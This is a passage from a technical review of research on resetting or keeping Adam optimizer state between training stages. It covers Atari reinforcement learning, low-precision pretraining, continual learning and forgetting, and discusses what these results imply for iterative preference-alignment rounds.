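Asadi and colleagues also measured the cosine between the first moment and the current gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Averaged over the 12 games, it was 0.389 just before a target update and −0.002 just after. The drop may be less informative than it looks because the two figures may not be comparable. The paper's notation implies that the first moment already included the gradient it was compared with, but then even completely unrelated gradients of equal size would give a cosine of $\sqrt{1-0.9^2} = 0.44$. The near-zero value probably comes from a first moment that did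 not yet include the new gradient.

Resetting the optimizer also helped with plain DQN, with two other optimizers and with RainbowPro, a variant that pulls the weights towards the previous target network. RainbowPro is especially relevant because preference training also penalises departure from a frozen model. On the full set of 55 games, Rainbow with resets at $K = 1{,}000$ had higher mean and median scores than standard Rainbow at $K = 8{,}000$. That comparison changed both $K$ and the use of resets, although $K$ had hardly mattered without resets in the smaller test.

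Resetting Adam produced only a small gain in simulated robot control with soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC moves its target network slightly at every step, which leaves no natural moment for a reset, so the experimenters reset Adam every 5,000 steps. Preference training that updates its reference gradually would also lack a natural moment for a reset.

The Atari experiments set $\epsilon$, the constant in Adam's denominator, to 0.00015, which is 15,000 times the usual value. This makes the first step after a full reset less abrupt, so resets were safer in these experiments than they would be in most language-model training.

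### Resetting only the step counter

Ellis and colleagues found nearly the opposite for a full reset. Their method, Adam-Rel, sets the step counter to zero when the objective changes but keeps both moments. They compared it with carry-over and a full reset, tuning the learning rate separately for each. On ten Atari games chosen to predict performance across the whole suite, DQN agents reached 65.7% of human-level performance with Adam-Rel, 28.8% with carry-over and 23.5% with a full reset.

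To find out why their results differed from those of Asadi and colleagues, Ellis and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same 12 games. The full reset again did worse than carry-over. Their agents with full resets roughly matched the published scores, but their carry-over agents did much better than the earlier ones, which largely explains the disagreement. A reset can look valuable because the other settings suit carry-over badly. The two groups also used different Atari settings and training lengths, and the interval between resets seems to matter. Ellis and colleagues estimated from the published graphs that the full reset at $K = 8{,}000$ had a higher median score than Adam-Rel at $K = 1{,}000$ (0.63 against 0.43, where 1 is human level), but a lower mean.

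Ellis and colleagues ran further tests with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm also used in RLHF. A PPO agent plays for a while, makes several passes over the resulting batch of experience, and then discards it. The researchers treated every new batch as a change of objective, so in their Atari runs they reset after every 16 updates. Adam-Rel beat carry-over in 33 of 55 games, with the largest gains in games the agents already played well. A full reset did significantly worse than Adam-Rel. In Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which each agent trained for a billion moves, a full reset did far worse than both Adam-Rel and carry-over. Sixteen updates are too few for a full reset to work well, because Adam's steps take about twenty updates to settle afterward.

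Adam-Rel's advantage in PPO may have little to do with stale statistics. At Adam's default settings and with steady gradients, resetting Adam's step counter shrinks the steps to between 0.15 and 0.32 times the learning rate over 16 updates. But the tuned learning rate on Atari was 0.002 for Adam-Rel, eight times the 0.00025 for ordinary Adam. Adam-Rel's steps would then have been 1.2 to 2.5 times as large as Adam's, with the largest at the start of each batch. The reset therefore acts as a small learning-rate schedule within each batch, and Ellis and colleagues compare its effect to learning-rate annealing. The tuned runs also differed in their gradient-clipping limit and in one setting of the reward estimate.

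The full reset on Atari used the same learning rate of 0.002 without the shrinkage, which may explain some of its poor performance there. But in Craftax-Classic, it used ordinary Adam's learning rate and still failed.

Gradient measurements support the schedule explanation. In Craftax-Classic, the gradient norm under ordinary Adam rose 29% (about 45% under Adam-Rel) and soon fell below its starting level. Preventing such a small overshoot can explain only a small part of the gain.

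### A new target and a new preference round

A DQN target update resembles the start of a new round of iterative DPO because both replace an older frozen copy of the network with a copy of the current one. But they affect the gradients differently.

In DQN, the gradient for a remembered move is proportional to the difference between the target and the current estimate. A new target can turn an estimate that was too low into one that is too high, which reverses the gradient. In DPO, the factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ that weights each preference pair is always positive, so replacing the reference can change how strongly a pair pushes the model but not the direction. If the developer replaced the reference and kept the same pairs, old momentum would probably still help somewhat, but the size of the gradients could jump by much more than 29%. The near-zero cosine in Atari is therefore a poor guide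 to this case. New preference pairs that contradict the old ones could still reverse the gradient.

The data also change more between alignment rounds than between DQN target updates. Between target updates in Ellis and colleagues' DQN runs, the agent added 1,000 moves to a memory of up to a million, so it trained on almost the same data before and after each update. Fu and Xue generated a new set of responses for each DPO round. Old gradient statistics are therefore less likely to suit a new alignment round than a new DQN target.

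Finally, those DQN runs contained nearly 10,000 target updates, compared with three rounds in Fu and Xue's experiment. A small benefit or harm from each reset could add up to a large difference in an Atari score but be too small to detect after three alignment rounds. Ellis and colleagues say they would like to see Adam-Rel tested in RLHF.

PPO collects new batches many times within a single round of RLHF, so a rule that resets Adam at each batch would reset it many times per round. The PPO results therefore don't measure the effect of resetting only between rounds. A full reset every 16 updates did poorly, but that isn't evidence against resetting every 1,500 updates.

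### When stored averages stop moving

Several groups have found that resetting the optimizer also helps in pretraining, which has no rounds and usually draws its data from the same mixture throughout. This suggests that statistics from an old objective are not the only problem resets address. In *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) traced much of the benefit to the way computers store Adam's averages.

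To save memory, developers often store the moments in 16, 8 or even 4 bits instead of 32. These formats can represent only certain values, and in BF16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, one step can lower the second moment by at most 0.1%, even if the new gradient is zero. That is less than half the gap, so the result rounds back to the old value. The stored number can therefore only increase, and only when a gradient is unusually large.

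Topollai and Choromanska call this stalling. If $\sigma^2$ is the typical squared gradient of a weight and its second moment has settled near that value, an update stalls when

$$\left|\frac{g^2}{\sigma^2} - 1\right| < R, \qquad R = \frac{\delta}{2(1-\beta_2)\,\bar m}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the resolution of the format ($2^{-7}$ for BF16), and $\bar m \approx 1.44$ adjusts for the uneven spacing of stored values. If gradients follow a bell curve, about 95% of updates to the second moment stall in BF16, and nearly all do in the 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Measurements on models with 60 million to 7 billion parameters were within three percentage points of the formula's predictions.

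Stalling depends heavily on $\beta_2$. For BF16, the same formula gives about 13% at $\beta_2 = 0.99$ and 3% at $\beta_2 = 0.95$. Some DPO experiments use these $\beta_2$ values.

Stalling could make a temporary mismatch at a round boundary last until someone resets the optimizer. In BF16, with ordinary rounding and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, an old second moment that is too large for the new round does not decay, so the affected weights would keep taking steps that are too small.

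After a reset, the second moment starts at zero, where the gaps between representable values are tiny, so most updates change the stored value. As the second moment grows, more updates stall, meaning they are rounded away and leave it unchanged. In BF16, Topollai and Choromanska measured stalling rates of 50% after about 50 steps, 80% after 360 and 90% after 700. Resetting early discards useful averaging, while resetting late leaves the optimizer with frozen statistics for a long time.

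They choose the reset period by balancing these two costs. Let $S(j)$ be the stalling rate $j$ steps after a reset, as a fraction of its eventual level and excluding any stalling that a reset cannot remove. They tolerate a value of up to 0.6, average the excess over the cycle, and reset at the first $K$ for which

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\left(0,\ \frac{S(j)-0.6}{0.4}\right) \ \geq\ \frac{2\beta_2^K}{1+\beta_2^K}.$$

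The right-hand side measures how much accuracy the average would still gain from more steps, and it falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the cycle gets longer. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the rule gives periods of about 1,116 steps for BF16, 320 for the 8-bit format and 224 for the 4-bit format. The tolerance of 0.6 was chosen by judgment, but the exact period mattered little. In BF16, any period from about 500 to 1,500 steps worked well.

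The clearest test trained a 100-million-parameter model in 32-bit precision and varied only how the optimizer stored its moments. Some runs also used stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the stored value is correct on average. The table shows the final loss on held-out text (lower is better).

| Storage of the moments | Neither remedy | Resets only | Stochastic rounding only | Both |
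|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 3.155 | 3.161 | not tested | not tested |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 3.181 | 3.158 | 3.156 | 3.155 |
| 8-bit | 3.193 | 3.159 | 3.160 | 3.155 |
| 4-bit | 3.199 | 3.166 | 3.182 | 3.160 |

Resetting the optimizer recovered most of the performance lost to low-precision storage but didn't help at full precision. Loss at full precision rose by 0.006, which is too little to establish harm without repeated runs. In BF16, stochastic rounding worked as well as resetting, without discarding any optimizer state. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with both methods ended with a loss of 2.77 instead of 2.91 in BF16, but that larger gain came from the combination.

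Resetting the first moment mattered much less than resetting the second. In a separate 8-bit test, resetting only the second moment gave a loss of 3.212, compared with 3.223 for resetting both. The second moment also mattered more in the Atari experiments, but there the reason was that the old values came from an earlier objective.

An experiment on alignment rounds should therefore store the moments in 32 bits, or at least use stochastic rounding in both branches. Otherwise, a reset could appear to help the model adapt to new preferences when it only repaired a numerical fault.

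### Resets combined with other changes

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, introduced periodic optimizer resets in pretraining to limit the effect of gradient spikes. They found that individual gradients sometimes spike to as much as 1,000 times their typical size. Because Adam squares gradients before averaging them, one spike can inflate the second moment for hundreds of steps. Their optimizer, SPAM, clears both moments every 500 steps, warms the learning rate up again over 150 steps, and scales down any gradient whose square exceeds 5,000 times its second moment.

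SPAM produced better language models than Adam at every size tested. At 1 billion parameters, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was 14.66 with SPAM, 15.22 with Adam and ordinary gradient clipping, and 16.13 with Adam without clipping. SPAM also helped in supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to alignment. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on commonsense questions averaged 66.7% on eight tests with SPAM and 63.4% with Adam, over ten runs.

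The experiments don't show that the resets alone produced these gains. Huang and colleagues varied the reset interval, the clipping threshold and the warm-up length one at a time, with the others in place. For a 130-million-parameter model, resetting every 500 steps worked better than resetting more or less often, but even the longest interval, 2,500 steps, allowed several resets in a 20,000-step run. They did not report a run with the same clipping and no resets. All their pretraining runs used BF16, so the resets may have worked partly by restarting stalled averages.

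In SPAM's experiments, leaving out the warm-up after each reset made the model much worse. Resets may be harmful in themselves, but the cause could also be Adam's step counter, which SPAM's published pseudocode doesn't show being reset when the moments are cleared. If the implementation also left the counter unchanged, Adam would overshoot after every reset, with steps of up to 6.6 times the learning rate. Developers who reset Adam between alignment rounds should check the counter before concluding that they need a long warm-up.

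Other groups have adopted the technique. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stable-SPAM*, found that SPAM performed best among several recent optimizers in 4-bit training but needed careful tuning of the learning rate. *Scalable Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining for LLM* (2025) gives a preliminary mathematical explanation of why resets might help. Its analysis assumes convex losses and a simpler optimizer with momentum but no second moment, so it leaves out the part of Adam's state that seems to matter most.

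*ReLoRA* (Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues, 2023) came closer to isolating the reset. Its method builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrices and trains a pair of thin matrices for each one, whose product is added to it. ReLoRA periodically merges this product into the frozen weights and starts a new pair. In the main experiments, it did this every 5,000 steps. Each time, it also zeroed all but the largest 1% of values in the optimizer state and warmed the learning rate up again over 100 steps.

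Lialin and colleagues tested these parts separately on a 130-million-parameter model. With restarted matrices and repeated warm-up, perplexity was 34.29 when the optimizer state was kept and 29.77 when it was reset. Without resets, the restarts gave no improvement over ordinary LoRA, which reached 34.17. They attribute this to old moments pushing the new matrices in directions the previous pair had already explored. With a reset but no new warm-up, training diverged.

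This is strong evidence that carrying over optimizer state can hold back a language model, but only when the old statistics belong to matrices that no longer exist. The same situation could arise in alignment if a developer merges a LoRA adapter into the model after each round and trains a new one, in which case reusing the old adapter's Adam state would make little sense. The result doesn't apply directly when a developer continues training the same weights or adapter.

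The benefit may also be smaller in a model that is already well trained. When Lialin and colleagues first trained all the weights normally for a while, LoRA reached 25.46 and the complete ReLoRA procedure 25.04. They did not test the optimizer reset separately in that condition, which is the one that resembles alignment. In supervised fine-tuning, ReLoRA did slightly worse than ordinary LoRA. The accuracy of a 770-million-parameter model on one language task stayed between 94.3% and 94.6% whether they cleared 85%, 92%, 95% or 99% of the optimizer state. The exact amount cleared therefore mattered little, but no run kept the state fully intact, so the test can't show whether clearing had an effect.

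### What happens to old behaviour

All these experiments score a network on what it is currently learning or on its final performance. An Atari agent keeps playing the same game after every target update, and a language model in pretraining is tested on held-out text from the same source as its training data. Neither score measures whether the network keeps behaviour from an earlier stage once training stops rewarding it. If a reset made a model learn new preferences faster by overwriting old ones, these scores would show the faster learning but not the loss of the old preferences.

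Ellis and colleagues suggest that Adam-Rel improves plasticity, because their agents succeeded more often at two hard Craftax-Classic tasks that agents learn only late in training. But they did not compare an experienced network with a fresh one on the same new task, so better exploration or better step sizes could also explain the result.

A small change to the Atari experiments would also have tested retention. An experimenter could train an agent on one game, train it on a second game with either the old Adam state or a fresh one, and then score it on the first game again.

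## Experiments that keep or reset the optimizer and measure forgetting

Continual-learning researchers have run tests much like the two-game experiment, mostly with supervised tasks. They train a network on one task after another and then score it on the earlier ones. A few have also varied which parts of Adam's state they keep when the task changes. In these tests, keeping the second moment usually reduces forgetting, but the effect of keeping the first moment ranges from harmless to very damaging.

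### Why the second moment might protect old behaviour

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a continual-learning method from DeepMind, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The loss on a new task becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2,$$

where $\theta^{*}$ is the set of weights at the end of the old task and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix and measures how strongly the model's output depends on weight $i$. Developers usually estimate it by averaging squared gradients on the old data.

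Adam's second moment is an average of squared gradients. Kang and Lee argue that it therefore roughly records which weights the old task needs, and that a reset discards this record. If the second moment is kept when the next task starts, Adam takes smaller steps on those weights without any penalty term.

Adam's second moment protects weights less than EWC does. Suppose one weight has an $F$ a hundred times larger than another's, and both receive the same new gradient. The EWC penalty leads to a step a hundred times smaller for the first weight, but Adam divides by the square root of the second moment, so its step is only ten times smaller. EWC also pulls weights back towards their old values throughout training. A large second moment only slows their drift from those values, and this effect fades as new gradients replace the old ones.

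The comparison with EWC is also loose because there is no single way to compute EWC's Fisher matrix, $F$. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, points out that the original EWC paper doesn't explain how to compute it, and that the most common method in continual learning is cruder than averaging each example's squared gradient. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) describes tests of Adam's stored squared gradients as a direct substitute for the Fisher matrix. In continual learning, the results depended on rescaling the stored values. When merging several fine-tuned models, the substitute could do worse if the models had not trained for long enough. A 58-step alignment round may also be too short.

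In DPO, a pair's gradient shrinks as the model learns it. If nothing else changes, the squared gradient is about 110 times smaller at a margin of 3 than at a margin of zero. The second moment at the end of a round therefore mostly reflects pairs the model still orders wrongly. Weights that encode the preferences it has learned best could look unimportant, and Adam would then do little to limit how far they move in the next round.

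### A thousand small regression tasks

Kang and Lee tested the two moments separately on 1,000 synthetic linear regression tasks, each with its own distribution of inputs. They trained one model on the tasks in order from largest to smallest, then measured its squared error across all of them. In one condition, every task had the same correct solution, so the model didn't have to forget one task to learn another. In another, the correct solution drifted from task to task. They also ran each version with smaller early steps, multiplying the $k$-th step of every task by $1 - 0.9^k$, which starts at 0.1 and is close to 1 after about 40 steps.

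The table gives the final error, averaged over 100 runs (lower is better).

| What each task inherits | Same solution | Same solution, smaller early steps | Drifting solution | Drifting solution, smaller early steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither moment | 2.19 | 0.65 | 23.45 | 18.20 |
| Second moment only | 0.15 | 0.13 | 17.77 | 17.81 |
| Both moments | 29.80 | 1.77 | 33.87 | 18.18 |
| Second moment averaged over all earlier tasks | 0.14 | 0.10 | 17.73 | 18.08 |

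In Kang and Lee's runs without a multiplier to shrink the early steps, keeping only the second moment cut the error from 2.19 to 0.15 when the tasks shared a solution. A model trained on all the tasks at once had an error of 0.18. But part of the improvement may have little to do with importance, because resetting only the first moment also makes Adam's early steps smaller. If the step counter carries over, Adam no longer corrects for a first moment that starts at zero. With steady gradients, the steps then grow by the same multiplier that Kang and Lee added in their other runs, $1 - 0.9^k$, where $k$ is the number of steps since the reset.

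The fairer comparison is therefore with the model that inherited neither moment but took smaller early steps, which had an error of 0.65. The gap between 0.65 and 0.15 is good evidence that the stored second moment was useful if the counter carried over, but weaker evidence if the counter restarted at every task, as it does in Kang and Lee's published algorithm. With a restarted counter and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, step $k$ of each task would be $\sqrt{1-0.999^k}$ times its usual size, which is 0.03 on the first step and 0.31 on the 100th. On short tasks, a slowdown of that size could account for much of the gain.

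Keeping both moments worked very badly, with an error of 29.80. The model also did worse on each task immediately after learning it (0.05, against 0.01 in the other three versions). Kang and Lee attribute this to leftover momentum, which pushes the model in a direction that suits earlier tasks. Taking smaller early steps reduced the error to 1.77, so most of the error came from the first few dozen steps of a task.

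For a developer choosing between loading a saved Adam state and starting with a new one, the first and third rows matter most, since a saved state normally contains both moments. The full reset did better in three of the four columns and tied in the last. Kang and Lee's experiment therefore supports a partial reset that keeps the second moment and discards the first, but it doesn't support full carry-over.

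Keeping the second moment also helped much less when the tasks conflicted. With a drifting solution and smaller early steps, it lowered the error only from 18.20 to 17.81. Alignment rounds that reward incompatible behaviour would resemble this condition more than the first.

### Word senses and other real tasks

Kang and Lee then built an optimizer around these findings, which they call Continual Adam. It resets the first moment at each new task and takes smaller early steps. It also keeps an average of the second moments from all earlier tasks, weighted by the number of training steps. If $c$ is the number of steps in earlier tasks and $v_c$ their average second moment, the denominator at step $k$ of a new task uses

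$$v' = \frac{k\,\hat v_k + c\,v_c}{k + c}.$$

Earlier rounds affect this average for much longer than they do in ordinary Adam. After three rounds of 1,500 steps, two thirds of $v'$ would still come from the first two. With plain carry-over, the value from before the third round would have a weight of only 22% at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and practically none at 0.95.

The main test used 20,399 tasks, one for each English word. In each task, a pretrained BERT model had to choose the right dictionary sense of the word in a sentence. With the AdamW version of the new optimizer, final accuracy across all words was 78.76%, compared with 61.63% when AdamW restarted for every word. Average forgetting fell from 25.98 to 5.50 points. Accuracy on each word just after training rose slightly, from 79.53% to 81.27%, so the drop in forgetting did not come from learning less.

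This large gain came from an optimizer that combined a long average, smaller early steps and a restarted first moment, rather than from plain carry-over. Most words in ordinary text are rare, so many of the tasks probably ended within a few steps, and the smaller early steps may have slowed training throughout those tasks. The word-sense results don't separate that effect from the influence of the stored second moment.

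Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, made the optimizer less important. With simple replay, Continual AdamW raised final accuracy from 74.48% to 79.78%. With a stronger form, which also trained the model to match its own earlier outputs, the gain was only 0.8 points. In alignment, how developers handle the optimizer state may likewise matter less if they keep earlier preference pairs in the training data.

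Continual AdamW raised final accuracy from 64.99% to 69.98% on 1,000 tasks that asked questions about objects in images. But on five quite different language tasks, including question answering, sentiment classification and database queries, it did about as well as AdamW with resets. The short sequence can't fully explain this result, because the method helped in most comparisons on two five-task image sequences. Kang and Lee suggest that it works best when tasks resemble one another. Several rounds of feedback on the same kind of conversation would fit that description, but a round on refusals followed by a round on coding might not.

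### How momentum contributes to forgetting

In Kang and Lee's experiment, leftover momentum did serious damage over 1,000 tasks. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, measured its effect in language models at every step across a single change of task. They trained three small models (Pythia-410M, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen3-0.6B) to classify the sentiment of a text for 600 updates, then to classify the topic of news articles for another 128. They kept Adam's state when the task changed, with $\beta_2$ at 0.99. Each model answered with a single token, and in half of the 18 runs the new task reused the old task's answer tokens.

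They divided the loss on the old task into two parts. If $S$ is the set of old answers and $y$ is the correct one, then

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = \underbrace{-\log p(y \mid x,\, S)}_{\text{confusion}} \; + \; \underbrace{-\log p(S \mid x)}_{\text{leakage}}.$$

Confusion is high when the model can't pick the right answer from the old set, and leakage is high when it gives most of its probability to tokens outside that set. After training on the second task, leakage had risen in all 18 runs, while confusion had fallen in 16. In the three Pythia runs with new answer tokens, the models never gave the correct old answer on the test texts, but they still chose it 63% to 81% of the time when restricted to the old answers.

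An aligned model might forget in a similar way. It could assign a higher probability to a polite refusal than to a harmful reply, but still write something else when generating its own response. A test of retention should therefore compare the model's probabilities for fixed responses and also check the responses it generates.

Ruscio and colleagues also divided every Adam step into a part from stored momentum and a part from the current gradient:

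$$\theta_t - \theta_{t-1} = -\frac{\alpha}{(1-\beta_1^t)\left(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon\right)}\Bigl(\underbrace{\beta_1 m_{t-1}}_{\text{history}} + \underbrace{(1-\beta_1)\,g_t}_{\text{current gradient}}\Bigr).$$

They estimated each part's effect on old answers by projecting it onto the gradient of the old task's loss. In all 13 runs analysed this way, history increased leakage over the course of training and the current gradient reduced it. In one Pythia run, leakage rose by 4.54 nats, where each increase of 0.69 nats corresponds to halving a probability. History contributed 4.59 nats and the current gradient −0.68, and the approximation left 0.62 unexplained.

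They then traced the history back to the steps that had produced it.

| Source of the stored gradient (same Pythia run) | Contribution to leakage, in nats |
|---|---|
| Inherited from the old task | +0.02 |
| New task, 1 to 4 updates old | −0.65 |
| New task, 5 to 16 updates old | +3.38 |
| New task, 17 or more updates old | +1.84 |

Momentum inherited from the old task accounted for less than half a percent of the total harm from history. Its contribution ranged from −0.04 to +0.13 nats across the 13 runs. Nearly all the harm came from momentum that built up during the new task, which a reset at the boundary can't remove because it doesn't exist yet. The inherited momentum would be expected to contribute little, because the average covers only about ten steps of a 128-step stage.

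Kang and Lee's far worse result is probably due to the number and length of their tasks. Their experiment had 999 task boundaries, and leftover momentum has no time to fade in a task of only a few steps. Alignment rounds of several hundred steps are closer to Ruscio and colleagues' experiment.

The breakdown by age doesn't prove that old gradients cause harm because of their age, so Ruscio and colleagues tested momentum directly. They copied models at updates 8, 32 and 64 of the new task and cleared the first moment in one copy, leaving the second moment and step counter unchanged. They rescaled the first step after the reset to the length it would have had without the reset, so that only its direction changed. They then trained both copies for 32 more updates.

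Under Adam, the copies with cleared momentum ended with a lower average loss on the old task for every model and random seed. The improvement averaged 0.127 nats for Pythia and 0.267 for SmolLM2. In Pythia, leakage fell by 0.227 nats and confusion rose by 0.100. Pythia's accuracy on the old task rose by 6.3 percentage points when it could answer with any token, but hardly changed when it could choose only among the old answers.

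Most of the advantage from clearing Pythia's momentum disappeared when the researchers compared copies that had learned the new task equally well. At one level of new-task loss, the copies with cleared momentum were 0.004 nats worse on the old task, and at an easier level they were 0.026 nats better. This suggests that clearing the momentum mostly slowed training. The researchers restored the length of only the first step. With steady gradients and a step counter carried over from earlier training, later steps would take about 40 updates to return to full size. Over 32 updates, the model would move about a quarter less than it would with full-size steps.

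The immediate effect of clearing momentum also varied. At update 8, one SmolLM2 run got worse at the old task if it kept its momentum and better if the momentum was cleared. In another run at the same update, keeping the momentum gave the larger gain. Momentum is also not necessary for forgetting. When Ruscio and colleagues trained Pythia without momentum (Adam's first moment), old-task loss rose more than under ordinary Adam in two of three seeds, and less than half as much as under Adam in the third.

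These experiments provide little evidence about resetting the second moment, because every copy kept it, and it affects both parts of every step. At $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the value inherited from the old task still had a weight of 28% after 128 updates, so it could have affected training throughout the new task.

### Rare tokens and Adam's smallest gradients

The second moment can also cause forgetting. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced a large share of the forgetting in continued pretraining to one part of the model, the output embeddings. Each token has one, and the model compares it with its internal state to decide how likely the token is to come next. When $t$ is not the correct next token, the gradient for its embedding $w_t$ is

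$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = p_t\, h,$$

where $p_t$ is the token's probability and $h$ is the internal state. If a token never occurs in the new data, every step pushes its probability down a little and none pushes it back up.

The embedding's gradients are tiny, but Adam divides them by the square root of their second moment, which is also tiny. Since the gradients keep pointing in much the same direction, they don't cancel in the first moment, and the embedding takes nearly full-sized steps. Han and colleagues trained English-centred models on Korean text and froze the output-embedding values with the smallest second moments. In five of the six settings they tested, this prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned about Korean.

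A simpler remedy was to raise $\epsilon$, the constant in Adam's denominator, from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ only for the output embeddings. This makes steps much smaller wherever the second moment is tiny. The change removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven settings, in models of up to 12 billion parameters. In an eighth setting, the smallest model was unstable at its usual learning rate.

Han and colleagues changed Adam's denominator and did not compare keeping its state with resetting it, but the mechanism suggests a case where a reset could do harm. Suppose a token is common in one round and absent from the next, and its embedding's gradients become a hundred times smaller. After a full reset, the embedding can take full-sized steps immediately. If Adam's state is kept with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the large second moment from the earlier round would still limit steps to about 2% of the learning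 rate after 1,500 updates. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, this protection would be mostly gone after 180 updates.

The effect is probably smaller in alignment than in a move from English to Korean. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned models on English instructions, which contained few unfamiliar tokens, raising $\epsilon$ prevented only 6% to 15% of the forgetting, compared with 30% to 43% for Korean instructions. DPO should weaken the mechanism further, because its two completions have opposite signs in the loss, so the preferred one pushes the probability of absent tokens down and the rejected one pushes it up. If the completions are similar, these pushes largely cancel, though Adam would still enlarge any consistent push that remained.

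### Comparisons between whole optimizers

Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, compared optimizers that have different kinds of memory, without resetting any of them. They trained small networks to recognise two handwritten digits, then two others, using Adam, plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, or RMSProp, which tracks the second moment of the gradients but not the first.

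After training on the second task, retention of the first was far better with RMSProp than with the other three optimizers. Less momentum also reduced forgetting, while a shorter second-moment average increased it. These effects match Kang and Lee's results for the two moments, although the two kinds of experiment are quite different.

Adam did poorly on this test and was the worst optimizer overall, but the rankings depended heavily on how Ashley and colleagues measured forgetting. Plain gradient descent was best when they measured how quickly a network relearned the first task. On a similar dataset of clothing images, all four optimizers retained almost nothing. The networks were shallow and learned from one example at a time, so the rankings may not apply to large pretrained models.

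In *How Weight Resampling and Optimizers Shape the Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Frati, Traft and colleagues (2025) found a case in which Adam seemed to help. They taught a small image network 100 handwritten characters, one after another. When they trained only the last layer with Adam at a low learning rate, the loss on a character kept falling long after training had moved on to others. Gradient descent with the same amount of momentum showed almost no such effect, so momentum alone can't explain it. They hypothesize that Adam's second moment may be responsible because of its link to the Fisher matrix.

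Training the whole network gave a less favourable result. After one pass through the characters, the best accuracy was 28.0% with Adam and 65.5% with gradient descent. After three passes, Adam was ahead, at 85.8% to 76.7%. The later passes repeated every character, so the three-pass figures combine retention with relearning. A series of alignment rounds that never returns to old data is more like the first pass.

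### Restarting the learning rate

In continued pretraining, developers train a finished language model on a new collection of text. They also have to decide whether to keep or reset Adam's state, and what learning rate to use, since the rate is usually close to zero by the end of the first run. According to *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023), lowering the rate further for each new dataset limits forgetting, but after enough datasets the model can barely learn, while raising it again (re-warming) restores learning but risks more forgetting.

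An appendix to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test of keeping versus resetting the optimizer. The researchers took a 405-million-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens of text and trained two copies of it on 40 billion tokens from another collection. One copy kept its Adam state and the other started with a new one. Both used the same schedule, which raised and then lowered the learning rate. Their validation losses differed slightly at first, but the researchers concluded that keeping the state made no difference in this setting.

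This experiment has the closest design in this section to the proposed test for alignment, and its result is consistent with how quickly the old optimizer state decays. With $\beta_2$ at 0.95, the old second moment has a weight below 0.01% after 200 steps. The new learning-rate schedule also began with a warm-up, which limits the effect of any early difference. The result doesn't rule out an effect with $\beta_2$ at 0.999, or in a round of only a few dozen steps.

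The learning rate affects forgetting. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) examines schedules that hold the rate constant between datasets instead of repeatedly lowering and raising it. In runs without replay, a constant rate of $3.75 \times 10^{-5}$ led to markedly less forgetting than one three times as high. The researchers reset Adam between datasets in their language-model experiments, noting that this is common when training starts from a published model.

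Developers who reset the optimizer at the start of an alignment round often restart the learning-rate schedule too. If the model then forgets more than expected, the higher learning rate is more likely to be the cause than the optimizer reset, at least when $\beta_2$ is 0.95.

### Faster learning and better retention

Asadi and colleagues found that discarding Adam's second moment helped Atari agents learn, whereas Kang and Lee found that keeping it protected old tasks. These findings are compatible because Adam moves weights slowly when their stored second moment is too large for the new gradients. This would appear as slow learning in the Atari scores, but it appears as protection in a retention test.

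If that were the whole explanation, Kang and Lee's models should have learned new tasks less well when they kept the second moment, but they learned them at least as well. However, Kang and Lee measured performance on each task at the end of training on it, by which time a slower model may have caught up. Their tasks also had a lot in common, so a model that remembered the old ones had less to learn. Atari scores, by contrast, depend heavily on how fast an agent learns, because it has to learn thousands of changing targets.

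The stored second moment can also be too small, and probably would be in iterative DPO after a reference reset. Keeping it would then make the steps too large, so in this case the full reset should protect earlier behaviour.

Kang and Lee's regression tasks may have avoided this problem because so many of them were short. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the second moment would average over many tasks, including the large gradients at the start of each. In a chain of three 1,500-step rounds, it mainly covers the last part of the previous round, when gradients may be smallest. Their result should therefore apply best to long chains of very short rounds on similar preferences. With a few long rounds and a new reference each time, the effect could be the opposite.

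## Experiments on warm-started weights and loss of plasticity

Resetting the optimizer changes how Adam computes the next updates but doesn't change the weights. If earlier training has made the weights harder to train, a new round will go badly whichever optimizer state the developer chooses. Several experiments help separate the effect of the weights from that of stale optimizer state. The researchers either reset the optimizer at each stage or used one with no second moment to go stale, and most of the loss in learning ability remained.

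### Warm starts on a growing dataset

In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained image classifiers on half of a dataset and then on all of it. They compared these warm-started networks with new networks trained on all the data from the start. Warm starting did not hurt accuracy on the training images, but it usually lowered accuracy on held-out images. The table gives held-out accuracy in percent, with the fresh start first and the warm start second.

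| Dataset | Residual network, gradient descent | Residual network, Adam | Three-layer network, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.2 / 51.7 | 78.0 / 74.4 | 39.4 / 36.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.2 / 15.5 | 41.4 / 35.0 | 11.6 / 9.9 |
| SVHN | 89.4 / 87.5 | 93.6 / 93.5 | 76.7 / 69.4 |

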